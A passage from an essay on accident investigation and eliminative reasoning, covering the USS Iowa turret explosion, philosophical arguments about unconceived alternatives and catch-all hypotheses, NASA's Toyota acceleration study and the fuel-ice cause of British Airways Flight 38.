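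In its 1990 interim report, Sandia said only that it could neither prove nor disprove the presence of a detonator. The Navy had lost track of the projectiles from the turret's left and right guns, but investigators later found them. The breeches of these guns had been closed, so the explosion could not have left anything on their projectiles. If the traces came from a detonator in the centre gun, these other projectiles should have had none.

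Sandia's final report, published as GAO's *U.S.S. Iowa Explosion* (1991), describes steel wool fibres on all three projectiles. Sandia's scientists could not tell the fibres on one projectile from those on another by shape or size. They also found 77 fibres on the centre projectile in grooves further forward, which the band had sealed off from the blast. The fibres varied in manganese content, so they had probably come from more than one pad of steel wool. A naval workshop had refurbished all three projectiles in 1982, and they may have picked up the same dirt there or since.

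Sandia also asked whether the fibres could have survived the explosion. They were typically about 0.04 millimetres thick and still had sharp edges. Sandia calculated that the burning propellant would have heated such thin fibres to about the melting point of iron within a twentieth of a second. Yet none looked melted. In the Navy's tests with a chemical device, almost no fibres ended up in the groove, and the surfaces had far more chlorine on them than those from the *Iowa*.

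The Navy's two most specific clues were no stronger. One was the plastic fragment, but the Navy had not recorded whether it came from the groove, and Sandia found the same plastic on a test projectile although the testers had apparently not used any. The other was a fibre that, unlike the rest, had a calcium-rich crust. Conahan (1990), in *Battleships*, told the Senate on behalf of the GAO that Sandia could not examine this fibre because the Navy could no longer find it.

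Sandia found no explicit physical evidence of a chemical device. This is strong evidence against the device the Navy described, which should have left more chlorine. It is weaker evidence against sabotage in general, since somebody might have used a device that left no trace. But an investigator who resorts to that explanation is using negative corpus.

### Pushed too far and too fast

Sandia still had to explain the explosion, or at least show that it could have had another cause. Both sides agreed that the rammer had gone too far, a fault that gunners call an overram. David Anderson, who led Sandia's explosives studies, recalled that this was the only undisputed hard evidence and that his colleagues kept coming back to it. His account appeared in the laboratory's staff newspaper, Sandia Lab News, in the 1990 issue whose front-page story was *CRF Scientists Study New Way to Destroy Aqueous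 Toxic Wastes*.

The Navy had estimated the overram at 21 inches from the links of the rammer's chain, which heat had discoloured where they stuck out of their housing. Karl Schuler of Sandia noticed deep gouges in the loading tray. The chain has links of two different lengths, so he could match links to gouges and work out where the chain had been when the explosion threw it backwards. He put the overram at about 24 inches, which would have squeezed the bags against the projectile, as an overram of 21 inches would not.

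Anderson's team then looked at what was inside the bags. Each held about 94 pounds of propellant in thumb-sized pellets, stacked upright in layers. To bring a bag to the right weight, workers laid a few extra pellets on their sides on top, called the trim layer. In the loaded gun, this layer lay against a pad of black powder at the end of the next bag. Black powder ignites much more easily than the pellets. In small test rigs, Sandia found that a hard enough blow could crack the trim pellets and throw off burning particles, which lit the black powder. Bags with fewer trim pellets were more dangerous.

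The hypothesis was that the rammer had driven the powder bags against the projectile at high speed. Crews normally rammed projectiles at about 14 feet a second and powder at only one or two. The rammer's operator was working his first live firing, and somebody had reported an unexplained problem with the centre gun just before the explosion. The powder hoist had not started back down, though its operator would have had 20 to 30 seconds to lower it if the rammer had moved slowly.

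The Navy answered that after the explosion the control lever was in a position corresponding to 1.7 feet a second, about the normal speed. Sandia replied that the blast might have moved the lever, perhaps by throwing the operator's seat against it. That reply removes the Navy's evidence for a slow ram without providing any for a fast one. Sandia's interim analysis suggested a speed of perhaps 6.5 feet a second, but its later figures made an explosion at that speed extremely unlikely. In its final report, Sandia concluded that nobody could determine the speed from the compression of the bags, because their lengths varied too much.

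The overram also could not be used to choose between the two explanations, because both required one. The Navy's sabotage explanation required an overram to break the glass tube, and Sandia's accident explanation required one to crack the pellets.

### The drop tests

The Navy at first dismissed Sandia's results as "not relevant" because they did not come from a 16-inch gun, but then agreed to try the experiment at full scale. At Dahlgren, testers strapped together a stack of five real powder bags, put an 800-pound weight on top to stand in for the rammer, and dropped the stack on a steel plate. On 24 May 1990, the day before Sandia was due to testify to the Senate, the 18th drop set off the powder and destroyed the apparatus. The Secretary of the Navy reopened the inquiry the same day and banned all firing of 16-inch guns.

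Some of the Navy's experts objected that a falling stack did not reproduce what happens in a gun. In response, the testers used a real rammer to push bags into a mock-up of the breech, and these tests also produced explosions. In both kinds of test, they put five trim pellets in the second bag. From the results, Sandia estimated that half of such stacks would ignite on hitting the plate at about 15 feet a second, the speed reached in a fall of three and a half feet.

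That is a small fraction of the height of the Navy's tower. The difference came from how the testers had arranged the bags and loaded the weight. The Navy's earlier tests had not reproduced the dangerous arrangement, so, like Boeing's tests of the 737 fuselage, they left out the condition that mattered. The early overram tests could hardly have reproduced it, because their bags contained wooden pellets, with powder only at the ends, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command.

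Even with real powder, a tester who picked bags at random might have tried for a long time without seeing an explosion. Navy inspectors opened more than 3,000 bags from the same batch as the *Iowa*'s, and 4.43% of them had between one and twelve trim pellets, the most sensitive range. (Most of these had a single pellet that had slipped out of place, which Sandia treated as equivalent.) A bag of this kind was dangerous in any of the four positions behind the first, so the chance that a random load of five was sensitive was:

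1 − (1 − 0.0443)⁴ ≈ 0.166, or one in six

From all the tests together, Sandia put the chance that a sensitive load would ignite at the rammer's top speed of 14 feet a second at 0.087, or one in eleven. Multiplying the two gives the chance of an explosion in any one high-speed overram:

0.166 × 0.087 ≈ 0.0144, or about one in seventy

Sandia thought the chance of an explosion in a high-speed overram with random bags could be as high as one in sixteen, allowing for statistical uncertainty. If the chance were one in seventy, a tester would need about 207 such overrams to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one explosion. Twenty tests without an explosion would then show very little, since that result would occur about three times in four.

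The one in seventy is the probability of ignition given a high-speed overram. Nobody knows whether there was one on the *Iowa*, so the figure can't tell us how likely it is that an overram caused the explosion, and it is a weak argument against Sandia. Admiral Frank Kelso, who had succeeded Trost, was right to call the test ignition a low-probability event, but it is also improbable that a sailor would build a chemical bomb to kill himself and his crewmates. Investigators who already know that an explosion happened have to compare the improbable explanations with one another. Neither side had the figures to do this, because nobody knew how often crews rammed powder at high speed or how often sailors commit this kind of sabotage.

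### The Navy withdraws its finding

In July 1991 Miceli, whom the Navy had also put in charge of the second investigation, again reported that he could find no accidental cause. He relied mainly on the position of the rammer, which the Navy still put at 21 inches. In its final report that August, Sandia called a high-speed overram "a possible cause".

On 17 October 1991 Kelso announced that the Navy could not determine the exact cause and expressed "sincere regrets" to Hartwig's family, as the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Apologizes for Tying Sailor to Blast* (1991) reported. The two investigations had taken almost two years and cost $25 million. Kelso defended the first as an honest attempt to weigh the evidence and still maintained that nobody had established a plausible accidental cause. But he said the Navy had no evidence of a deliberate act either, and no "clear and convincing proof" against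 Hartwig.

Kelso therefore accepted Milligan's main premise but did not draw his conclusion. NFPA 921 asks the same of a fire investigator who has no explanation left that evidence supports, though some readers may find it evasive. Kelso was less fair to Sandia. By then the Navy's own tests had shown that an overram could set off the powder, so an accident was possible, though nobody could explain why the rammer had gone so far or prove that it had gone fast.

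People on both sides have since claimed more than this. Lefeave and Doran write that the drop tests closed the fault tree and replicated the event in the *Iowa*'s gun, but the tests only replicated an ignition, in bags the testers had prepared for the purpose. In a recent Sandia Lab News retrospective, *How Sandia helped clear fallen sailor's name*, the laboratory states that the Navy "formally exonerated" Hartwig, which is stronger than anything Kelso is on record as saying. Sandia's scientists were more careful at the time. Jim Borders, who led the chemical analysis, told the Sandia Lab News in 1990 that "we did not prove the Navy wrong" and that his colleagues had only pointed to another possible scenario.

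The Navy could make the guns safer without knowing which scenario was true. It lifted the ban on firing after more tests, and two other battleships fired 1,182 rounds in the Gulf War without an accident. Those rounds provide little evidence about the overram hypothesis, since crews who ram powder at the proper speed do not test it. Sandia recommended adding a mechanism to control how fast and how far the rammer could travel, and redesigning the powder bags to eliminate the trim layer. The Navy had redesigned the bags by August 1991.

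## Whether every alternative can be ruled out

Investigators who have crossed every cause but one off a list still need a reason to think the list was complete. Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about whether anyone ever has such a reason. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, doubted it in the case of physics. Spelled out, his doubt has four steps:

1. Refuting one of two hypotheses proves the other only if there is no third.
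2. In mathematics, logic sometimes guarantees this. A whole number that isn't even must be odd.
3. In physics, the two hypotheses are usually just the two that somebody has thought of.
4. An experiment that refutes one of them therefore doesn't prove the other.

*Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"* (Konstantinou, 2022) quotes Duhem asking, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" Duhem's question shows only that another hypothesis is possible, and anyone who treated every bare possibility as a reason for doubt could never conclude anything.

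### Stanford's argument from history

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the American philosopher Kyle Stanford tried to show that such alternatives are likely as well as possible. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives:

1. Elimination is reliable only if scientists can be reasonably sure they have considered all the plausible explanations.
2. In the past, scientists typically failed to think of plausible alternatives to the theories they favoured.
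3. Today's scientists are probably failing in the same way.
4. So nobody should believe today's best theories insofar as they rest on elimination.

In *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, Magnus (2009) sets out the last three steps in nearly this form. Stanford's examples are alternatives that later scientists accepted, not far-fetched possibilities such as a demon who deceives everybody.

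Most of his evidence for the second step comes from three nineteenth-century biologists, whose cases Ruhmkorff (2011) summarises in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*. Charles Darwin thought that the features of parents directly caused those of their offspring. He did not consider that both might have a common cause, the material we now call genes. Francis Galton overlooked the possibility that a unit of heredity takes effect only in combination with others. August Weismann did not think of a way for specialised cells to carry full copies of an organism's hereditary information.

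Three biologists working within about 25 years are a small sample. The philosophers Forber and Godfrey-Smith also object that Stanford's evidence is about individuals. Other scientists soon thought of what these three had missed, and today's scientific community is much larger and better connected. Stanford answers that today's community is also more conservative. Muntean (2022) reports in *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"* that Stanford thinks modern scientists are better than their predecessors at testing theories but worse at coming up with radically new ones.

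Ruhmkorff also argues that scientists may be bad at noticing alternatives, but it doesn't follow that there usually are any, just as being bad at noticing tigers doesn't mean there is usually a tiger nearby. Stanford's sample can't settle this, because he studied theories that scientists later replaced, all of which had alternatives. He could not include theories that scientists still accept, since nobody knows whether they have plausible rivals.

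This is a good reply to anyone who claims that a given theory probably has unconceived rivals. It helps a scientist who wants to use elimination less, because people who can't reliably think of rival theories also can't be sure that there are none.

### From fundamental science to broken machines

Stanford directs his argument at theories about remote parts of nature, such as what matter is made of or the distant history of the Earth. He accepts that eliminating alternatives often works elsewhere. Magnus gives the example of a murder in a secluded manor with five suspects. If the evidence clears four of them, the fifth is the killer. Sometimes we know that nobody else was in the house, even though a sceptic could raise the possibility.

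A broken machine is like the manor in some respects. Engineers designed it, they usually have the drawings, and its parts obey well-known physics. Any new explanation for a burst pipe must be consistent with what metallurgists know about steel. Muntean similarly argues that if scientists expect to unify two theories, the evidence for one can eliminate alternatives to the other, including ones nobody has thought of.

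Engineers can know all the parts of a machine without knowing all the ways they interact. A machine with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and nobody checks them all. The reviewers of the H3 rocket overlooked internal debonding, and Boeing's engineers did not expect small cracks in a 737 to link up, though neither failure involved unknown laws of physics.

Stanford's argument therefore applies less strongly to machines. The explanation missing from the list is probably a familiar process in an unfamiliar place or combination. Investigators have some chance of finding it by searching systematically, whereas such a search would probably not have led Darwin to genetics.

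Engineers could also collect better evidence than Stanford's. Investigators sometimes learn the true cause long after they drew up their first list, as they did with the Comet, so engineers could go through past investigations and count how often the first list included the true cause. This sample would contain successes as well as failures, so it would avoid Ruhmkorff's objection. The count would still be somewhat too optimistic, because investigators are more likely to establish the cause when the evidence is good and the list is easy to complete.

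### The catch-all hypothesis

An investigator who completes a list with "something else", which the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony named the catch-all hypothesis in 1970, also has to give it a prior and a likelihood. The prior is hard to choose, but the likelihood is harder. The catch-all stands for all the unlisted hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on, so its likelihood is a weighted average of theirs:

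P(E | catch-all) = P(E | H₁) × P(H₁ | catch-all) + P(E | H₂) × P(H₂ | catch-all) + …

Nobody can calculate this sum, because it includes hypotheses that nobody has thought of. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote of the catch-all's "utter intractability".

To see how much this matters, suppose that a pump has burst. Investigators give corrosion (A) a prior of 0.5, excess pressure (B) 0.3 and a faulty weld (C) 0.1, which leaves 0.1 for the catch-all. They then find a pattern of cracks that neither excess pressure nor a faulty weld can produce. Corrosion can produce it, but does so only one time in ten, so the likelihood under A is 0.1. If x is the likelihood under the catch-all, the posterior of A is:

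P(A | E) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 × x)

| Catch-all's likelihood (x) | Posterior of corrosion | Posterior of the catch-all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 67% |

The investigators have the same evidence in each row. Without the catch-all, they would have put corrosion at 100%, because it would have been the only cause left on the list.

Investigators can still set a minimum probability for corrosion without knowing x. Because x is a likelihood, it can't be greater than 1, so anyone who accepts these priors should give corrosion a probability of at least 33%. If corrosion produced such cracks more than one time in five, it would more likely than not be the cause, whatever the value of x. Ignoring the catch-all is most dangerous when the surviving explanation fits the evidence badly, and investigators who are relieved to have one explanation left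 may not check how well it fits.

### How far elimination can go

Ruhmkorff gives a general model of this in a later paper, *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*. When evidence counts against one hypothesis, the others gain the probability it loses, and the catch-all gets a share. If none of the evidence counts against the catch-all, the highest probability that hypothesis A can reach is:

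P(A) / (P(A) + P(catch-all))

For the pump this is 0.5 / 0.6, or 83%, as in the first row of the table. In that row the cracks are equally probable under corrosion and under the catch-all, so they don't favor either. To get above 83%, the investigators need evidence that is more probable under corrosion than under the catch-all.

If Stanford is right, the limit is lower, because at least one unconceived explanation is probably as plausible as the best one on the list. The catch-all should therefore have about the same prior as the best explanation, so elimination alone can never raise that explanation above about 50%.

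An investigator using the model still has to choose a prior for the catch-all and decide what to do when somebody thinks of a new cause, as the Mars Observer board did in its final days. Bayes' rule can't provide a prior for a hypothesis that nobody had considered. The philosopher John Earman described two options, which are to "shave off" some of the catch-all's probability and give it to the new hypothesis, or to set all the priors again. Ruhmkorff adds that a good new explanation may even be a reason to increase the catch-all's probability, because it shows that the list was incomplete.

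Ruhmkorff tentatively concludes that scientists may choose their own level of optimism about unconceived alternatives. The "cathedral" of the title is science, and scientists may not live to see whether their theories last. Some of them will work harder if they believe those theories, and science may benefit. This defence does not transfer well to accident investigation, because an overconfident investigator may return a dangerous aircraft to service, which is a more serious harm than a physicist's wasted career.

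### The no-alternatives argument

Ruhmkorff finds it hard to see how anyone could get evidence against a theory that nobody has stated. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, suggest a way. They argue that a long, unsuccessful search for alternatives is itself evidence for the theory that has none:

1. Scientists have looked hard for alternatives to a theory and found none.
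2. This is more likely to happen if few alternatives exist than if many do.
3. So the failed search makes it more probable that there are few.
4. The fewer alternatives there are, the more likely it is that scientists have already found a correct theory.
5. So the failed search makes the theory more probable.

"Correct" here means consistent with all past and future observations, which is a weaker claim than being true. The mathematical proof of the conclusion relies on five assumptions, including that the failed search bears on the theory only through what it indicates about the number of alternatives, and that this number is independent of how hard the problem is. The proof allows for infinitely many alternatives, provided that nobody is certain of this.

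As an invented example, suppose the theory is equally likely to have few alternatives or many, and has a 90% chance of being correct if it has few and a 30% chance if it has many. Its overall probability is then 60%. Suppose a search for alternatives would fail to find any 80% of the time if there were few and 40% of the time if there were many. After a failed search, the probability that there are few rises from 50% to 67%, and the probability that the theory is correct rises from 60% to 70%.

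But a search can also fail because the problem is too hard. If it would fail 95% of the time with few alternatives and 90% with many, the theory's probability rises only from 60% to about 61%. Dawid and colleagues concede that a failed search may support the view that the problem is too hard for us more than it supports the theory. In a summary for general readers, they warn that the increase may "only be a tiny little bit". They also give the Higgs particle as an example where the argument worked. Physicists had been fairly sure since the mid-1980s that it existed, because they saw no other way to make particle physics consistent, and experimenters at CERN eventually found it.

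Philosophers disagree about how much the proof achieves. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objected that it cannot persuade anybody who doesn't already accept that a theory can gain support without observations of what it describes. Tushar Menon argued that a failed search for alternatives matters only if one chooses implausible priors for how many there are. Dawid replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the necessary priors are reasonable in a field with a record of success.

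That condition is a problem for unprecedented failures, which may have no such record. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (Herzberg, 2014) drew attention to the assumption about difficulty and proved a more general version of the theorem. The assumption looks doubtful for machines, because a more complicated machine tends to have more ways to fail, each harder to find. A failed search is also weak evidence if the searchers looked in the wrong way, as the Navy did in its early tests of the USS *Iowa*'s powder bags.

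### Reasoning about possibilities nobody has thought of

Shimony and Salmon preferred to leave out the catch-all and calculate only among the listed hypotheses. An investigator can do this because the ratio between the probabilities of corrosion and a faulty weld does not depend on the catch-all. The investigator can then conclude only that if the cause is on the list, it is probably a particular one. This is an honest way to report an elimination, as long as readers remember the condition.

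De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends keeping the catch-all. "Awareness growth" means coming to consider a possibility that one had not been aware of. De Canson identifies three premises in the case against catch-alls:

1. Catch-alls are unintelligible, because nobody can specify what they contain.
2. Nobody can assign a probability to an unintelligible hypothesis, because nobody can tell how the evidence bears on it.
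3. A model should not include hypotheses to which nobody can assign a probability.

De Canson disputes all three but puts most weight on the objection to the second. Suppose someone receives a wrapped book and can think of only two kinds, novels and poetry. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient can sensibly expect the book to be something else, without any idea what. People can also fully understand two hypotheses and not know which is more likely. So being able to describe a hypothesis is different from being able to judge its probability.

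On the first premise, de Canson points out that a layperson may understand two named theories of physics no better than the hypothesis "neither of these". On the third premise, some probabilities are harder to judge than others, and a rule excluding hypotheses whose probabilities are hard to judge would also exclude many ordinary ones.

The reply to the second premise is convincing but limited. An investigator can reason about the catch-all as the recipient of the book does. If a machine is new and its makers have missed causes before, the catch-all should have a large prior. But the investigators of the pump also needed to know how often an unknown cause would produce a particular pattern of cracks, and they can't learn that from this kind of background knowledge. De Canson claims only that there is no general obstacle to judging catch-alls, so the one in the pump example may still be difficult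 to judge.

### Lists from logic and lists from memory

Some lists of explanations are complete because nothing could fall outside them. If a machine explodes, the energy came from inside it or from outside it. When investigators exclude one of these, they exclude every explanation of that type, including those nobody has thought of. For example, if they can show that everything inside the machine held too little energy to do the damage, then some of the energy must have come from outside, because energy is conserved. They don't need to list the ways that a battery or a fuel tank can explode.

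Investigators make most of the lists in accident reports from memory, handbooks, earlier accidents and discussions with colleagues. Crossing "faulty weld" off such a list excludes only faulty welds. Even a long list of this kind, unlike "inside or outside", can omit a possible cause, and crossing off every entry would not rule that cause out.

The entries in a logically complete list are often too broad to test. The energy from outside might have come from lightning, a collision or a bomb, which leave different traces. Ruhmkorff gives an example from the study of human origins. Humans evolved only in Africa, only elsewhere, in both, or not at all, and no fifth answer is possible. But as genetic data accumulated, researchers began comparing more complicated hypotheses about how much different populations had interbred, and the list's completeness was of little help because its entries were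 too broad to distinguish between them.

Investigators can combine the two methods. They use logic or physics to divide the possibilities into a few broad classes, exclude any class that a measurement or a law rules out, and then list particular causes within the classes that remain. The final list still depends on memory, but there are fewer classes in which an unconceived cause could fall.

### Unintended acceleration in Toyota cars

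In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles in the United States because the accelerator pedal could stick or get trapped by a floor mat. Members of Congress asked whether electronics could also be making cars accelerate. Since the 2002 model year, the Toyota Camry had used sensors, software and a motor to control the throttle instead of a mechanical link from the pedal. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, asked NASA's engineers to investigate.

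NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) describes a search made under unusually favourable conditions. The engineers had the design drawings, the source code and six cars bought from owners who had complained, but no car that would reliably repeat the failure. A typical complaint described an acceleration that lasted for seconds or minutes, left no physical evidence or fault code, and never happened again.

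The team used physics to narrow the search. An engine needs more air to produce much more power, and the throttle controls the air, so errors in fuel injection or ignition could not increase power much by themselves. Any electronic cause of the most serious incidents therefore had to open the throttle, and the team calculated that the opening had to exceed 25 degrees. This excluded any electronic cause that would not open the throttle that far, including causes nobody had thought of.

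The team drew up fault trees and considered six theories from outsiders to find out what could open the throttle. One theory was that magnetic disturbances from solar activity might affect the sensors. NASA replied that many complaints involved older cars without magnetic sensors, and that the sensors worked at field strengths more than ten times those normally found on Earth. The team also exposed the six cars to electromagnetic interference well above the levels required for certification. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none sped up.

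Two possibilities remained. The first was a double fault in the pedal sensors that imitated a signal from the driver. NASA took apart a faulty pedal from a car whose owner had complained and found that a tin whisker, a thin crystal that can grow from tin-plated surfaces and conduct electricity, had connected the outputs of the two sensors. With this fault, a car could respond jerkily and reach full throttle if the driver pressed the pedal slowly, but the throttle closed when the driver let go. The throttle could open without the driver only if a second fault occurred at the right time and within a precise range of electrical resistance. The first fault should usually have triggered a fault code, and warranty records showed no rise in such codes to match the complaints.

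The second possibility was that a software error opened the throttle while the computer kept controlling fuel and ignition normally, and the monitoring system missed the error. The team searched more than 280,000 lines of code with several automated tools and found no way this could happen.

NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings. But the engineers wrote that no reasonable amount of testing could prove such a complex system free of errors, and that the absence of proof that it was at fault "does not vindicate the system". They had not studied faults related to timing margins, and they could not observe what happened inside the engine computer during their tests. No car or diagnostic tool recorded the state of the software before an incident, so a software fault could have left no trace.

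The U.S. Department of Transportation's announcement was less careful. In it, Ray LaHood, the Secretary of Transportation, said that "the verdict is in" and that "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* cites a newspaper report in which he added "Period." In the department's announcement, the leader of NASA's team said only that NASA had found no evidence of an electronic cause.

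The gap between these two statements depends on how likely the search was to find a fault if one existed. Suppose somebody initially thought an electronic cause was 20% likely. If the study had a 90% chance of finding such a cause, finding none should lower that probability to about 2%. With a 50% chance, it should fall only to about 11%. Nobody has a figure for the real study, and it would differ between types of fault. NASA was probably much more likely to notice a car's sensitivity to interference than a rare timing error it had not looked for. Outsiders also had difficulty judging the search. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy critical of the study, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to determine how the two agencies had reached their conclusions.

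The lack of physical traces did not help distinguish between the explanations, because neither an intermittent electronic fault nor a driver pressing the wrong pedal would leave any. NASA noted that pedal mistakes cause some incidents of this kind, but that nobody can estimate how many.

The complaints provided better evidence. If electronic throttles had often caused unintended acceleration, by any mechanism, complaints should have risen when Toyota introduced the throttles. NASA found no consistent rise across Toyota's models, although complaints increased after publicity. This counts against any common electronic cause, including those not on NASA's list. It is weaker evidence against a rare one, because drivers reported unintended acceleration only about once per 100,000 vehicles a year, and NASA warned that voluntary complaints may not give accurate rates.

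Regulators could make cars safer without first listing every possible cause of failure. NASA's engineers pointed out that a system in which the brake overrides the throttle protects against electronic, software and mechanical failures. NHTSA said it would consider requiring such systems, along with event data recorders, in all passenger vehicles.

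## How to test an explanation when the failure cannot be repeated

NASA's engineers never had a Toyota that reliably repeated its fault. Accident investigators are often worse off, because their machine is wrecked and the evidence they most need may have burned or melted. They can't repeat the failure, but they can test an explanation by working out what else would be true if it were right and then looking for it.

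### From a damaged scene to a prediction

Forensic engineers, who investigate why machines and structures fail, mostly follow the same steps. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a textbook chapter on accident investigation, illustrates several of them with a July 1999 fire aboard the cargo ship *Nanticoke*.

1. Investigators preserve the evidence. They record where things lie before anyone moves them, and secure any recordings. The Navy failed to do this on the *Iowa*.
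2. They build a timeline, noting for each event who or what acted, what happened and when, without adjectives. On the *Nanticoke*, an engineer cleaned a fuel filter on a generator and tested it for leaks at about 15:00. The chief engineer found nothing wrong at 15:15. Shortly after 16:00 an alarm went off and he found the engine room full of smoke, so the fuel must have begun to escape in between.
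3. They list hypotheses. Fuel had sprayed from the filter, and either an uncovered exhaust manifold or a hot tap on a cylinder head had lit it.
4. They work out what each hypothesis predicts. Both predict a smoky engine room, so the smoke can't help to choose between them.
5. They look for traces that only one hypothesis predicts, such as a spray pattern that reaches the manifold but misses the tap.
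6. They try to reproduce the mechanism, for example by spraying fuel from a similar filter at a similar manifold.

The fourth step is easy to skip in a hurry. The chapter's charting method makes it easier to skip because it has no symbol for "either this or that". The *Nanticoke* chart therefore shows the whole generator as the ignition source, and a reader could miss that nobody knew which part lit the fuel. The chapter recommends experiments to settle such questions, but acknowledges that investigators often struggle to get the resources for them.

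### British Airways Flight 38

On 17 January 2008, a British Airways Boeing 777 from Beijing was approaching London Heathrow when its right engine lost power at 720 feet. The left engine lost power seven seconds later, although the tanks still held more than ten tonnes of fuel. The aircraft hit the ground 330 metres short of the runway, and everyone survived.

*Report on the accident to Boeing 777-236ER, G-YMMM, at London Heathrow Airport* (Sleight and Carter, 2010) describes how investigators from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) narrowed their search to one stretch of the fuel system before they knew what was restricting the flow. The valves that meter fuel into the engines had opened fully, which should have let through more than 38,000 pounds an hour, but the engines were getting only 5,000 to 6,000. The high-pressure pumps had fresh damage of a kind caused by low pressure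 at the inlet, so the restriction was upstream of them. The pumps in the fuel tanks had given no low-pressure warning, so it was downstream of those.

The investigators examined that stretch and found no obstruction. Ice was an obvious candidate, since it would have melted before they looked. They could rule out wax because samples showed no wax crystals above −57°C and the fuel in the tanks had never fallen below −34°C. Radio interference would have disturbed more sensitive systems first. But the fuel contained no more water than another 777's fuel, and without positive evidence of ice the argument would have been negative corpus, which means accepting a cause only because the others have been eliminated. The mechanism also had no precedent. Researchers had known since the 1950s that water in jet fuel could freeze and clog filters, but nobody had identified the danger of ice building up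 along the pipes and then coming loose all at once.

The most direct test would have been to fly the route again. The investigators rejected this because they could not control the weather and did not fully know what conditions produced the ice. They also estimated that ice would have to block about 95% of a component's cross-section to restrict the flow as severely as on Flight 38. Pressure sensors would not have detected a blockage much smaller than that, and the fuel was too cloudy for cameras. The investigators considered putting a whole 777 in a climatic chamber in Florida, but that test had similar problems.

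### Making the ice

The investigators tested the explanation in pieces instead. On the flight, both engines had sped up normally three times during the approach and lost power on the fourth. Rolls-Royce, the engine maker, put drilled metal plates into the fuel line of a test engine to restrict the flow. With a plate 25 to 45 feet back in the aircraft's pipes, the test engine did the same, because it could first use up the fuel between the plate and the engine. A blockage at the fuel-oil heat exchanger, where hot engine oil warms the fuel, would probably have stopped the engine from speeding up even once.

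This left two explanations. Either something had been partly blocking the pipes for a while, or a mass of ice had reached the heat exchanger suddenly, just before the fourth attempt. The engine tests alone slightly favoured the first.

Boeing built a rig from a fuel tank, pumps, pipes and a heat exchanger. When its engineers injected water straight into cold fuel, as little as 25 millilitres could form enough ice to restrict the flow through the exchanger, but only at about 100 times the water concentration used to certify aircraft. The test showed that ice could clog the exchanger, but not where the ice had come from.

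Boeing rebuilt the rig with pipes from the crashed aircraft, set them at the angles they have in level flight, and circulated fuel with a more typical amount of water. After three hours at −12°C or −20°C, one or two millimetres of ice lined the pipes. At −34°C there was very little, because ice sticks best between about −5°C and −20°C. Twice, the engineers melted the ice from the pipes near the engine and collected about 90 millilitres of water, more than three times the amount that had restricted the exchanger.

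They still had to get the ice to come loose. The AAIB's *Interim Report 2* (2009) describes the attempts in order:

| Test | Result when the engineers increased the flow |
|---|---|
| Three hours of ice, cold exchanger | No restriction |
| Six hours, cold exchanger, first run | Flow fell to 11,000 pounds an hour |
| Six hours, cold exchanger, second run | Flow fell to 6,000 |
| Hot exchanger, first run | Flow fell to about 11,000, probably because of ice at the pump inlet |
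| Hot exchanger, second run | Flow fell to 17,000, with no sign of ice at the pump inlet |

The second run with a cold exchanger matched the fuel flow that Flight 38's right engine received, but no hot oil flowed through the exchanger to melt the ice, and ice had also gathered at the pump inlet. The last run had the fewest confounding factors, but its restriction was much weaker than in the accident. The AAIB wrote that it "demonstrated the principle". The trade magazine FlightGlobal reported that investigators had managed to "replicate" the constriction, but they had reproduced its mechanism without its severity.

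The results also varied for no apparent reason. Several six-hour runs with the same batch of fuel at the same temperature left anything from almost no ice to a layer six millimetres thick.

### The oil pressure in the right engine

Better evidence that the ice had reached the heat exchanger came from the flight itself. A clogged exchanger cools the engine oil less well, and warmer oil is thinner, so its pressure drops. An older blockage further back in the pipes would not be expected to cause this drop before the engine lost power. Investigators found in the recordings that the right engine's oil pressure had begun to fall as the engine was speeding up for the last time, when it should have risen. They had only a few data points, but these favoured a blockage at the exchanger. The recording ended too early to show the same for the left engine.

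In November 2008 another 777 with the same type of engine lost power in one engine over Montana while flying from Shanghai to Atlanta. Its fuel was at −22°C, the same temperature as on Flight 38 when the engines failed, and the engine's oil temperature rose. The crew followed procedures introduced after the Heathrow accident, and the engine recovered. This unplanned event was closer to a repetition of the Flight 38 failure than any test on the rig.

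Investigators also searched the records of 175,000 flights. According to the AAIB's summary of the final report, only Flight 38 combined low fuel flow in the cruise, high flow on the approach and cold fuel. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost any flight is unique if one combines enough features, and because the Atlanta flight lost power in the cruise, before any approach.

The final report came out in February 2010, two years after the accident. The investigators "determined" that the restriction in the right engine was at the heat exchanger. For the left engine they wrote "most likely", because they could not totally rule out a restriction elsewhere. They thought it very unlikely, though, that a separate mechanism had acted within seven seconds of the first. They listed the release of ice as a "probable" causal factor and warned that ice made on a test rig may differ from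 ice formed in flight.

This wording fits the evidence well. The remaining doubt did not delay repairs. In its interim report eleven months earlier, the AAIB had asked for design changes. Rolls-Royce modified the heat exchanger, and the European regulator made the new version compulsory.

### The Falcon 9 explosion

On 1 September 2016 a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket exploded at Cape Canaveral during preparations for a routine engine test, destroying the Amos-6 communications satellite on top. Gizmodo's *Musk believed a sniper took out a Falcon 9 rocket in 2016* reports that the cause was not immediately obvious and that engineers developed several theories. Later that month SpaceX announced that the failure had started with a large breach in the helium system inside the upper stage's oxygen tank. The helium vessels might have been faulty, SpaceX might have filled them dangerously, or something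 might have hit the rocket from outside.

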